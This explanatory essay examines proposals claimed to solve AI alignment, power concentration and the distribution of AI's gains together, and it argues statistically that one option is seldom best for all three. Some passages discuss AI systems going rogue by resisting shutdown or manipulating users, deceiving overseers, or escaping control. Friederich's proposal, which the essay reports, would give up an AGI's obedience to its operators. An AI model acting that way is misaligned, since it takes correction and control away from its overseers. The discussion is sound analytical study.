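# Bundled solutions to AI alignment, power concentration and distribution: why they often fail and how to assess them

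## The three problems and what a bundled solution claims

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a bundled solution is a proposal that its supporters present as solving several problems together, usually alignment, power concentration and distribution. The alignment problem is that AI systems may fail to do what people want. Power concentration is the risk that a small number of people gain control over decisions that others can no longer contest. The distribution problem is that the income, services and access that AI produces may go mostly to a few people. Some people expect an open, decentralised network of AI systems to solve all three problems, while others expect the same of public ownership or a single international project. These expectations are hard to test because people use the names of the problems loosely and often do not say how much they expect the solution to achieve.

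### What the three words mean

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what a specified person or group wants it to do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, with designers or users as the people in question, and distinguishes this technical matter from the ethical question of which goals or values a system ought to follow. The person or group whose goals the system should follow is its alignment target. An online shop's assistant that steers customers towards expensive goods may be well aligned if its target is the shop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the general point that a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions may leave its users with less control. The same paper distinguishes alignment from control. Developers keep control of a system that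 is aligned with them, but they might also keep control of an unaligned one if their safety measures are strong enough. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. It calls a concentration of power extreme when three conditions are met: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Much of the worry about AI comes from the last condition. Rulers and company heads have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, their refusal would no longer threaten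 those in charge. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that governments also depend on citizens for taxes. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, it would lose this self-interested reason to look after its citizens.

By this standard, a dominant market position is only a warning sign. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs, but courts, legislatures and rivals can still act against all three.

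Distribution concerns who receives what AI produces. Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the research organisation GovAI. A country could have excellent access to AI services and no share in the profits, so a promise to "share the benefits" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these will be shared. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls both "sharing" and "benefits" nebulous and contested. Economic growth alone does not determine who gains. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI replaces lose, workers whom AI makes more productive gain, and workers who build AI gain most.

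### Solving two problems and missing the third

Alignment can fail even if thousands of firms, towns and households each run their own AI system, none of them can dictate to the rest, and the income reaches everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or manipulating the people who use it. He points out that many AIs with different motives could go rogue separately and end up with all the power between them, even while fighting and trading with one another. Spreading ownership among humans offers little protection if the systems do not obey their owners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more cautiously that concentrated access gives a few organisations too much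 authority, that wide diffusion makes dangerous capabilities harder to monitor, and that neither pattern is "automatically safe".

Alignment could succeed and still serve a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a would-be dictator needs an aligned system, since nobody could steer a misaligned one reliably enough to build a dictatorship with it. This is misuse, meaning that people deliberately use a working model to harm or dominate others. The dictator might pay every citizen a comfortable income, which would solve much of the distribution problem, but citizens would still have no means of removing him, and he could stop the payments whenever he liked. 80,000 Hours describes a less dramatic scenario, in which a council of American officials and AI executives comes to control most of the tax base and decides how to redistribute income, perhaps generously.

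An aligned system could serve a dictator, but whether it would depends on the target it is aligned to, and developers can try to build systems that refuse. *PowerBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, measures how much a model helps a user who seeks to shift power. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have policies against some uses of this kind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that some approaches to alignment would not, in principle, increase the risk of misuse, but they think many current techniques plausibly do.

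Distribution can also fail alone. AI systems could do as their owners say, and voters could still be able to remove governments, while nearly all income went to people who own capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives a reason to expect this. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this was probably wrong about the past, when capital needed labour. Extra hammers lose value if there are not enough hands to use them, and the hands gain value. Robots that can replace the hands would remove this check on inequality. *Dos Capital*, a reply by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists what the argument takes for granted, including that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they control their own decisions, and that everyone respects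 property claims indefinitely. The argument therefore describes distribution going wrong in a world that has avoided a loss of control to AI.

This third case is less clear-cut than the others because Stead and Hobbs treat economic capture as one route to power: a developer could make its AI available to everybody, keep almost all the gains, and become dominant that way. A society with extreme inequality might therefore soon lose the ability to remove its government. The three problems have separate definitions, but each can cause another, so a defender of bundled solutions can fairly reply that a measure that interrupts one cause may help with several problems.

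### Problems that arrive already merged

Lists of AI risks often combine power concentration and unfair distribution, which these cases show can occur separately. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. One risk was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The description that the experts read included the causal claim that concentrated power was "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits", which barely fits the case of the generous dictator.

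The 80 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk were the ones eligible to rate its severity. The average came to 3.47 out of 5, with an 18 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. It is hard to say what the 18 percent is a probability of. Catastrophic harm could mean losses of more than $100 billion, and it could also mean "authoritarian lock-in", so an expert worried about monopoly and an expert worried about tyranny could give the same number. Their written comments suggest that they did have different things in mind:

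- One pointed to the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 stock index, mostly AI companies, which now make up 38 percent of it.
- Another expected established firms to squeeze out AI start-ups, at a cost of up to $10 billion to investors and creditors.
- A third imagined three AI corporations selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance.
- A fourth worried about poorer countries without AI infrastructure of their own.

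Competition law might deal with the first two of these and do very little about surveillance.

The survey also had a separate category for inequality and worse jobs, so distribution appeared twice, while power never appeared by itself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may have masked important distinctions, but explain that a finer division would have asked too much of people already filling in a long survey. That seems a fair defence. They took the categories from an earlier taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Other organisations group the problems in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists "Power concentration and exacerbated inequality" as a single item. Such groupings cause difficulty when a policymaker treats a single item as one problem and looks for a single remedy.

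The word "alignment" covers several aims. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three in the research literature. Task Reliability means that a system does what people want it to do. Social Judiciousness means that the system, as people actually use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance means that the system does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear here is that a highly capable system will escape human control.

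Progress on one of these problems can set back another. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers intended and still feed addiction or political polarisation. Reducing a chatbot's false statements serves Social Judiciousness, because fewer people are misinformed. But a researcher concerned with takeover may object that the same work makes the system more competent, and so better at deceiving its overseers if it is misaligned. Jha and colleagues argue for these conflicts conceptually, with some examples, and leave open how often they occur in practice. They also accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve more than one aim.

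The ambiguity in "alignment" matters for bundled solutions because some researchers count inequality and oppression as failures of Social Judiciousness. If alignment includes Social Judiciousness, "aligned AI would spread its benefits fairly" is close to true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how to spread them. If alignment means only that a system tries to do what its target wants, the same sentence is a prediction that could turn out false.

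### One mechanism or several measures

A bundled solution is either a single mechanism or a package. A single mechanism is one rule, institution or technology that its supporters expect to serve several goals. A package is a set of measures that people adopt or reject as a whole. A proposal's name may not make clear which it is. An "international AI project" might be one shared laboratory, or a laboratory together with an inspection regime and a treaty on profits.

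Single mechanisms and packages of measures need different evidence. The main question about a single mechanism is whether the feature that helps with one problem makes another worse. A package can address each problem with a separate measure, so no single measure has to solve all three. The doubts are whether the measures work better together than apart, whether anyone will adopt all of them, and what happens if one drops out.

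Taxation shows how far the answers can differ, even within the single problem of distribution. Where a monopolist supplies AI, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* favours a profit tax in principle, because it falls on pure rents (roughly, income beyond what the firm needs to keep supplying) and does not distort what people earn before tax. Early in the transition, however, those rents grow too slowly to cover displaced workers' losses. Redistribution that leaves nobody worse off then requires a second tax, on the workers who produce AI, and the right mixture changes as AI becomes more productive. If the model is right, a government that tried the profit tax alone would see it fall short and might wrongly give up on the combination. Success with both taxes would also give it no grounds for keeping only the profit tax.

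### Helpful, best or enough

Supporters of a bundled solution, such as public ownership of AI companies, may be making any of three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that public ownership would make each of the three problems less severe. A stronger claim is that it is the best available option for each problem. A supporter may also mean that it is enough, so that a country with public ownership would need no further measures on alignment, power or distribution.

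Different evidence would refute each claim. Public ownership does not help with each problem if it makes any one of them worse. It is not the best option for all three if a rival does better on even one, though it might still be the best overall for someone who cares most about the other two. A realistic case in which public ownership is in place and one of the problems persists would show that it is not enough. Being the best option does not imply being enough, or the reverse. The best treatment for a disease may not cure it, and a treatment that does may be slower or more expensive than another cure.

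It is hard for a solution to be enough for even one problem. Carlsmith defines solving the alignment problem as building superintelligent AI agents, gaining safe access to their main benefits, and avoiding a loss of control to rogue AI. He warns that under heavy competition this would not be "enough on its own", because it does not guarantee that one developer could safely keep up with extremely incautious rivals.

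The experts in the Delphi study expected a broad effort against AI risks to help but not to be enough. Saeri and colleagues asked this large group of specialists to imagine that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The experts expected severity to fall for all 24 risks, but they still saw at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from each. For power centralisation and unfair distribution, their estimate of that chance fell from 18 to 11 percent. These are beliefs about an unspecified set of policies, and different experts may have imagined different ones, so we cannot conclude from them that any particular package would work.

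Jha and colleagues find a similar gap in the objection that the different aims of alignment mostly support one another. They grant that some techniques help with several aims, but they do not accept that the aims are broadly complementary, because they have found no positive argument for it in the published literature. The same caution applies to critics of bundles. Showing that public ownership would leave a good deal of inequality in place refutes the claim that it is enough, but not the claim that it helps.

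## Proposals that offer one answer to all three problems

Proposals of this kind would do one of five things: spread AI capability widely, give the public ownership of AI companies, build advanced AI in a single international project, make an AI answer to all of humanity or to no operator, or stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each proposal depends on a series of causal steps. Public ownership, for instance, has to change what companies do before it can make AI safer. Supporters argue for some of these steps and assume others, and most don't claim that their mechanism would solve all three problems.

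### Spreading capability widely

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has spent decades designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. His June 2026 post, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, responds to plans that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published for a period in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Anthropic wanted developers in several countries to be able to pause together and verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and to make AI strengthen defence faster than attack. Goertzel objects that each company treats a single lever as if it controlled the whole system. He applies the same objection to decentralisation, which he thinks prevents some disasters, leaves others possible, and is "certainly not" automatically safe.

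What he defends is a particular design. Hyperon, his team's AI framework, combines neural networks with explicit logic and with programs that evolve by trial and selection. It would run on ASI Chain, a blockchain network (a shared record that many computers maintain and nobody owns). Whether such a network is safer than a closed laboratory depends, he argues, on seven "hinges":

- **Chokepoint:** Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can easily find and watch? Hyperon should run on ordinary, scattered machines, so Goertzel thinks nobody could enforce a pause on it.
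- **Observability:** Can people tell what the system is doing? They have to guess a language model's goals from its behaviour, whereas they could read Hyperon's chains of inference and the programs it writes.
- **Takeoff:** Does self-improvement speed up gradually or leap ahead? He does not know, but he expects small, readable changes to be safer at any speed.
- **Forkability:** Can someone take a copy and run it for their own purposes? A copy of Hyperon would lose the network's shared knowledge, reputation system and coordination, which he thinks would make it much weaker.
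- **Lead-scaling:** Does the network stay ahead of breakaway copies? He expects it to improve faster as more people and machines join.
- **Offence and defence:** Does AI help attackers or defenders more? Thousands of independent participants could find and patch faults, though he grants that no patch can recall a released pathogen.
- **Stewardship:** Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? The network would pursue some blend of its participants' aims, which he considers closer to general welfare than a company's profits or a state's dominance.

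Goertzel avoids the word "alignment" because people use it both for an AI that shares our values and for one that never does anything horrible to us. He aims for the second, which he calls "acatastrophe". An AI that ignored every instruction but harmed nobody would meet this goal without being aligned with any user.

His argument for how to reach this goal has three steps. Readable reasoning lets many people notice a dangerous change, the network's lead over breakaway copies gives them time to respond, and shared governance gives them a reason to respond in the general interest. He supports the claims about readable reasoning and the lead by explaining how Hyperon works. But he assumes that its reasoning will stay readable once it is far more capable than its readers, and he leaves open whether Hyperon will reach AGI at all. The claim about shared governance is mostly an assumption too. He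 says the network's objective would be a blend "by construction", but gives little reason to think that the participants would represent everyone else. His argument that power would be dispersed is shorter. No company owns the network, and anyone who leaves with a copy gives up most of the network's advantage.

He acknowledges three weak points in this case. An attacker may need only a brief lead in one field, such as synthetic biology, while defenders have to cover every field. A determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it. Large investors might also capture the network's governance where votes depend on financial stakes. He plans to counter this by weighting votes by reputation and limiting what the collective may do, but he calls capture an unsolved engineering problem. He says a second post will offer a technical remedy for the other two.

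Goertzel says little about distribution. He worries that rich countries will adopt something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while nobody pays for one in the Central African Republic, but he says he will mostly leave such issues aside. He calls his design the strongest available bet against catastrophe, which makes it the best option for only one goal by his account, and he adds that it is "not the whole of AI safety".

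Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, makes a case that does not depend on any one design. In *Two AI futures to choose from* (July 2026), he contrasts a "Singleton" world, where trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI and safety depends on its design, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has access to many powerful AIs and safety comes from checks and balances. He argues mainly from history that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects accidents and malicious use in a Plural world, as with earlier technologies. But he thinks fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, and he puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict access.

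Naam develops the argument further in a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He argues that broad access lets defenders secure their own sites, and that competition between several closed models carries much less risk than one dominant laboratory. Open weights, a model's trained parameters published for anyone to run or modify, weaken monopoly further. Summarising his views, his interviewers add that language models do not lock in users as operating systems do, so customers could keep switching between them at almost no cost. If that is right, a plural market could last. These arguments address power and security against human attackers, but their link to alignment is weaker. Naam would "love to see" the whole AI community use one another's systems to check one another's systems. This is a hope about what developers will do, and it assumes that the AIs doing the checking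 are reliable enough. On distribution, the Plural world provides access to AI by definition, but Naam does not explain how access would lead to a share of the income. He says that most technologies have improved lives "in the aggregate", which does not establish who benefited.

Naam also says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His preference for many AIs therefore depends on his estimate of how dangerous a single uncontrolled system could be. Someone who shares his fears about tyranny but thinks that danger is greater could reach the opposite conclusion.

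Companies have made a version of this position a policy demand. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reads it as an attempt to persuade the US government not to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds.

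The signatories attribute all the benefits to publishing the weights. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can then build on an advanced model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. More organisations compete in models, chips and cloud services, which lowers costs and keeps the gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Customers can run a model on their own machines, so no supplier can lock them in. Outside researchers can examine the model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders against cyberattacks get tools comparable to the attackers'. The signatories add that closed models don't guarantee safety, because people can break into or misuse them and because relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

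The signatories argue most fully for the link from open weights to competition. They assume that lower costs will lead to a fair division of the gains, and they speak only of sharing those gains across the American economy. Their discussion of safety mainly concerns security, hidden failures and misuse. They do not mention systems that resist their own users, so any benefit for alignment depends on the unstated assumption that outside testers would find and correct such a tendency. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They claim only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. Goertzel rejects simply releasing weights as a strategy. Anyone can copy a model released this way and train away its safeguards, and he counts an uncoordinated swarm of such models among the dangers his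 network should avoid.

### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders accepts that a few companies will build the most powerful AI and wants the public to own half of each. In a June 2026 *New York Times* article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI is built on a public resource, because companies trained their models on the books, code, art and conversation of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth, as Norwegians do through a national fund worth more than $2 trillion that draws on oil revenue, and as Alaskans do through annual dividends.

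The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock, and a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares. This single transfer would give the public both a vote and an income. Sanders introduced a bill later that month. According to a press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, so that the public's stake was in the AI business.

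The argument for how the fund would address distribution is the most concrete. At the valuations of the time, the fund would hold about $7 trillion. A 5 percent dividend would come to $350 billion a year, enough for the promised payment of just over $1,000 to each person in America. If the companies kept growing, the proceeds could later help pay for health care, education and housing. This assumes that the gains from AI raise the share prices of the companies the fund holds, and not mainly the profits of their customers or of foreign firms.

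The proposal is meant to disperse power through the votes that come with the public's half-share. Sanders argues that a handful of billionaires now decide the future of AI, and that these votes would let the government overrule them. He relies on the method of appointment to keep the commission from serving one party. He assumes that the commission would keep representing the public, despite how much is at stake for whoever controls it.

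The fund's link to alignment is the weakest of the three. Sanders mentions the fear that an AI smarter than people could come to act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences", and he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The fund would help only if the commissioners recognised a dangerous project and voted to stop it despite the lost income. Sanders does not explain how they would recognise one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?*, adds two tentative reasons the fund might help. A public shareholder might give more weight to AI risks than ordinary investors do, and public ownership might calm the more immediate fear of corporate domination, leaving people more attention for complicated dangers.

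Other supporters of public control prefer a different approach. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's goals and do not flatly oppose taking the stock, but they think there are better ways to achieve those goals. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes their alternative, an "AI Public Option", in which federal or state governments would develop and run their own models through public institutions. Instead of giving the public a say inside private companies, as the senator's plan does, this would give people an alternative to those companies' models, so it would need enough people to use the public ones.

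### One shared international project

Under national ownership, other countries could still race ahead, or fear that the owner will. Some proposals therefore give many states joint control of the most advanced AI. The clearest example is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis published in 2023. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it jointly, ban all other advanced AI development, and share the benefits equitably among themselves. Companies could still develop narrow AI for particular tasks.

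Much of this chain depends on the consortium having no rivals. Its researchers then need not cut corners to stay ahead, so they can put safety first. Strong security keeps dangerous models from thieves, and joint control prevents any one company or state from acquiring the technology alone. The proposal argues that the absence of a race would lead to greater caution, but it assumes that patient research would eventually produce an aligned system, that states could detect secret projects elsewhere, and that the managers of the world's only advanced AI laboratory would stay answerable to its members. Distribution depends on a separate promise among the signatories, since they could share a laboratory without sharing income.

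A stricter version would give a council of states a veto over each use of the system. This addresses power concentration directly, because no member could then use the system against the others. But the council's votes would matter only if the system obeyed them, so this version assumes the system is aligned. It would also need a separate rule for dividing the income.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, an older and milder proposal from 2023, separates the parts that MAGIC combines. It suggests that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps through a joint project set up by governments. It also says the world will probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This agency would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could limit how widely a system was deployed. It would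 focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. The proposal gives it no role in sharing income, and lists the technical means of making superintelligence safe as a further need and an open research question.

### An AI that answers to everyone or to no operator

In every arrangement so far, some group of people still instructs the AI, whether network participants, commissioners or member states. Other proposals change what the AI is aligned to.

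In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. For example, if a majority today wanted to persecute a minority but would no longer want to if they knew more, the AI would not carry out the persecution.

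On power, Yudkowsky argues that the AI's programmers have no right to impose their own values on everyone else. People would also have less reason to fight over who builds the AI if it served all of humanity. Humanity's improved wishes would determine distribution, so a fair division depends on those wishes agreeing on one. On alignment, the proposal addresses whom the AI should be aligned with, but Yudkowsky treated building an AI that keeps its goal while rewriting itself as a separate technical problem. He later described extrapolated volition as too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

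In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies in the transition to artificial general intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich rejects obedience as a goal for AGI. He argues that an AGI that always tried to do what its operators wanted would concentrate enormous power in their hands, and he thinks someone would almost certainly exploit that power catastrophically sooner or later. Electing better operators would only delay this, because each new group would pose the same danger. He suggests that if liberal democracies allow AGI at all, they should develop it as a social project over several generations, so that it eventually lives alongside people and is not any operator's tool.

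Friederich argues in detail that obedient AGI risks concentrating power, but his argument that independent AGI would be safe is more tentative. An AGI that can refuse a dictator can also refuse a legitimate government, so his scheme depends on a slow development process to give it dispositions that people can live with. He presents his picture of the result as preliminary, and he addresses power and catastrophe more than income. He intends that his AGI would not be aligned with its operators in the usual sense.

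### Halting the development of superintelligence

The last family of proposals would avoid these choices, at least for now, by not building the system. Yudkowsky now supports this approach. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, because developers cannot reliably choose the goals of the systems they train. If they are right, a halt has to cover the whole world, since a single defector could cause this outcome. Goertzel disagrees with their premise and calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

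An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, who heads Yudkowsky's research institute, covers tracking computer chips, setting thresholds for training runs, inspections, and an agreement between the United States and China. These measures are meant to gain time. They assume that advanced AI will keep needing large amounts of specialised hardware that inspectors can find, an assumption that Goertzel's chokepoint hinge puts in doubt. The episode also raises the question of who should steer a superintelligence even if researchers solve alignment, a question that a halt postpones.

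Halting the development of superintelligence prevents anyone from losing control of it, but doesn't show how to align it. A halt also denies every government and company the power that superintelligence would bring, though it doesn't limit the power they can already get from existing AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) comes closer to linking these goals by calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. This would give the public a say in whether to proceed, but the statement sets no condition on who would own the technology afterwards or receive the income.

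Supporters of other families of proposals have moved towards restricting AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders raised the idea of banning superintelligent AI, less than three months after introducing his bill (Josephine Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Axios, 2026). He evidently does not regard public ownership as enough. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed, Demis Hassabis signed more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Because Amodei's proposal would only slow development, it would allow more time for safety work but set no lasting limit on what anyone may build.

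The table lists each proposal's links to the three goals. A link is "argued" if the proposal's supporters give a reason or an example for it, and "assumed" if the proposal needs it but they offer little support.

| Proposal | Alignment | Power concentration | Distribution | What supporters claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's decentralised network | Argued: people can read and correct the system. Assumed: this holds for very capable AI | Argued: no single owner, and copies are weaker. He concedes that capture is unsolved | Set aside | The best bet against catastrophe |
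| Naam's plural AI | Assumed: AIs can reliably check one another | Argued from history and competition | Access is part of the proposal; income not addressed | Better than a singleton, unless one model could threaten extinction |
| The Microsoft open-weights letter | Argued for security and testing. Assumed: testers would catch a system that resists its users | Argued: more competition and less lock-in | Argued: competition spreads gains. Assumed: the division is fair | Helps with growth, competition and safety |
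| Sanders's wealth fund | Assumed: commissioners recognise and stop dangerous projects | Argued: public votes can overrule owners. Assumed: the commission stays representative | Argued: dividends for every American | Gives the public control and a share of the wealth |
| MAGIC | Argued: no race, so more caution. Assumed: research succeeds | Argued: joint control. Assumed: managers stay answerable | A promise to share among member states | Greatly reduces the risk from advanced AI |
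| Coherent extrapolated volition | Assumed: engineers can make an AI keep to this goal | Argued: no group imposes its values | Assumed: humanity's improved wishes would agree on a fair division | The right target for a later, well-understood AI |
| Friederich's symbiotic AGI | Gives up obedience to operators. Assumed: an independent AGI stays benign | Argued: no operator to misuse it | Not a main concern | A tentative alternative to obedient AGI |
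| Halting superintelligence | Argued: no superintelligence, so no loss of control to one | Argued for future systems; existing AI not addressed | Not addressed | For Yudkowsky and Soares, necessary for survival |

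## Why the best option for one goal is rarely the best for three

We have a statistical reason to doubt that any single proposal is the best available option for alignment, power concentration and distribution, even before looking at its details. Gregory Lewis explained it in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis describes signs of bias in someone like Oliver, but it would be surprising for the opera to be best for both goals even if Oliver were unbiased.

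### Why the winners differ

Lewis imagines scoring many options on two goals and plotting each option as a point. If the goals are unrelated, which he calls no convergence, the points form a shapeless cloud, and the best option for one goal is no more likely than any other to be best for the second. Under strong convergence, the points lie on a straight line, and the same option is best for both. Most pairs of goals show weak convergence, where options that do well on one goal tend to do well on the other, but the correlation is far from perfect. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but it would be surprising if the best sprinter were also the best discus thrower.

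One reason is that doing extremely well on one goal involves trade-offs with others. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of others, so running and throwing ability can be correlated in the general population but not among champions. The same could happen in AI policy. A country without a competent AI regulator could probably make progress on all three problems by setting one up. Once it has taken the easy steps, further progress on one problem may set back another.

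The other reason is chance, which can make the best option differ from goal to goal even where there are no trade-offs. In an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2015), Lewis supposes that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread), and about 500 are three above. We would expect about eleven of the 500 to also be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the ten. Each of those eleven has a total of five, which beats the total of four for someone in the smaller group with average conscientiousness. The ten most intelligent people are richer on average, but the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

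### The odds of winning on all three goals

We can calculate the odds exactly for two proposals, A and B. Suppose their scores on each goal follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), nothing favours either proposal in advance, and every pair of goals has the same correlation, r. A wins a goal if its score minus B's is positive, and these differences also have correlation r between each pair of goals.

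For two of the goals, the same proposal wins both half the time if r is 0, because the results are like two coin tosses. In general, the chance that the same proposal wins both is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. At r = 0.5, that angle is π/6, so the chance rises to two-thirds.

Three goals make three pairs. If one proposal wins everything, it wins both goals in all three pairs. Otherwise one proposal wins two goals and the other wins one, so the results match in exactly one pair. If p is the chance that one proposal wins everything, the average number of matching pairs is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. That average must also equal three times the chance for a single pair, which gives:

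p = 1/4 + 3·arcsin(r)/(2π)

Doubling the classical formula for the chance that three normal variables are all positive gives the same answer, because either proposal could win. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits the formula to David (1953), and *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) lists it with the one- and two-variable versions.

| Correlation between goals (r) | Same proposal wins two given goals | Same proposal wins all three |
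|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 42% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 78% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, which is high for social questions, there is a 50% chance that neither proposal is better on all three goals. At −0.5, the lowest correlation that all three pairs of goals can have at once, the differences between the proposals on the three goals always add up to zero, so neither proposal can be better on all three.

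Adding options makes it much less likely that one is best for every goal. With ten options and no correlation between goals, the best option for the first goal has a 1 in 10 chance of being best for the second and the same chance for the third, so its chance of being best for all three is 1 in 100. For the eight proposals in the previous section's table, it would be 1 in 64. Correlation improves these odds, but it has to be strong. With ten options and only two goals, r must reach about 0.78 before one option has an even chance of being best for both.

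Nobody has measured r for AI proposals. It is probably positive across all conceivable policies, because a badly run policy tends to fail at everything. But people seriously debate only the proposals that look promising overall, which changes the correlation. Suppose two goals correlate at 0.5 across all policies, and a policy gets attention only if its average score on the two is at least two standard deviations above the mean. Among the policies that pass, the correlation is about −0.54, because a policy that is weak on one goal can pass only by being very strong on the other. So the goals may conflict among leading proposals even if they generally go together.

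### What would make a single winner less surprising

Lewis says his argument is weaker when there are few options, the correlation is strong, or the scores have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

If the only choices were giving to the opera and hurting people, giving to the opera would be better for almost any goal. Similarly, a supporter who compares public ownership of AI companies only with doing nothing may find it better for all three goals, but won't learn how it compares with a good tax or a good safety law.

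The number of options also depends on how finely we divide them. Lewis's example of a suspicious claim was that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. A reader replied that "vegan" covers many diets, so the best diet for each goal could be vegan even if no single diet was best for two of them. Lewis accepted that this makes the claim less surprising, but noted that vegan diets are a minority of all possible diets, so it would still be odd if the best diet for every goal were vegan. "Public ownership" also covers many options. Bernie Sanders's wealth fund might be the best form of it for distribution, and publicly run AI models the best form for dispersing power. A government that adopted only the fund would then get only the first of those advantages.

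A strong correlation usually has a common cause, and supporters can strengthen their case by identifying it. Another reader recalled an argument that several advantages of vegan food have the same origin. Animals evolved to survive rather than to be eaten, so they spend much of their energy on moving and thinking. This makes meat production waste land and water, and it is also why farmed animals suffer. The argument doesn't extend to taste or health. The MAGIC proposal for a single multinational AI laboratory also has a common cause, the absence of rivals. But that cause applies only to alignment and power, and doesn't support the separate promise to share income.

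### Heavy tails

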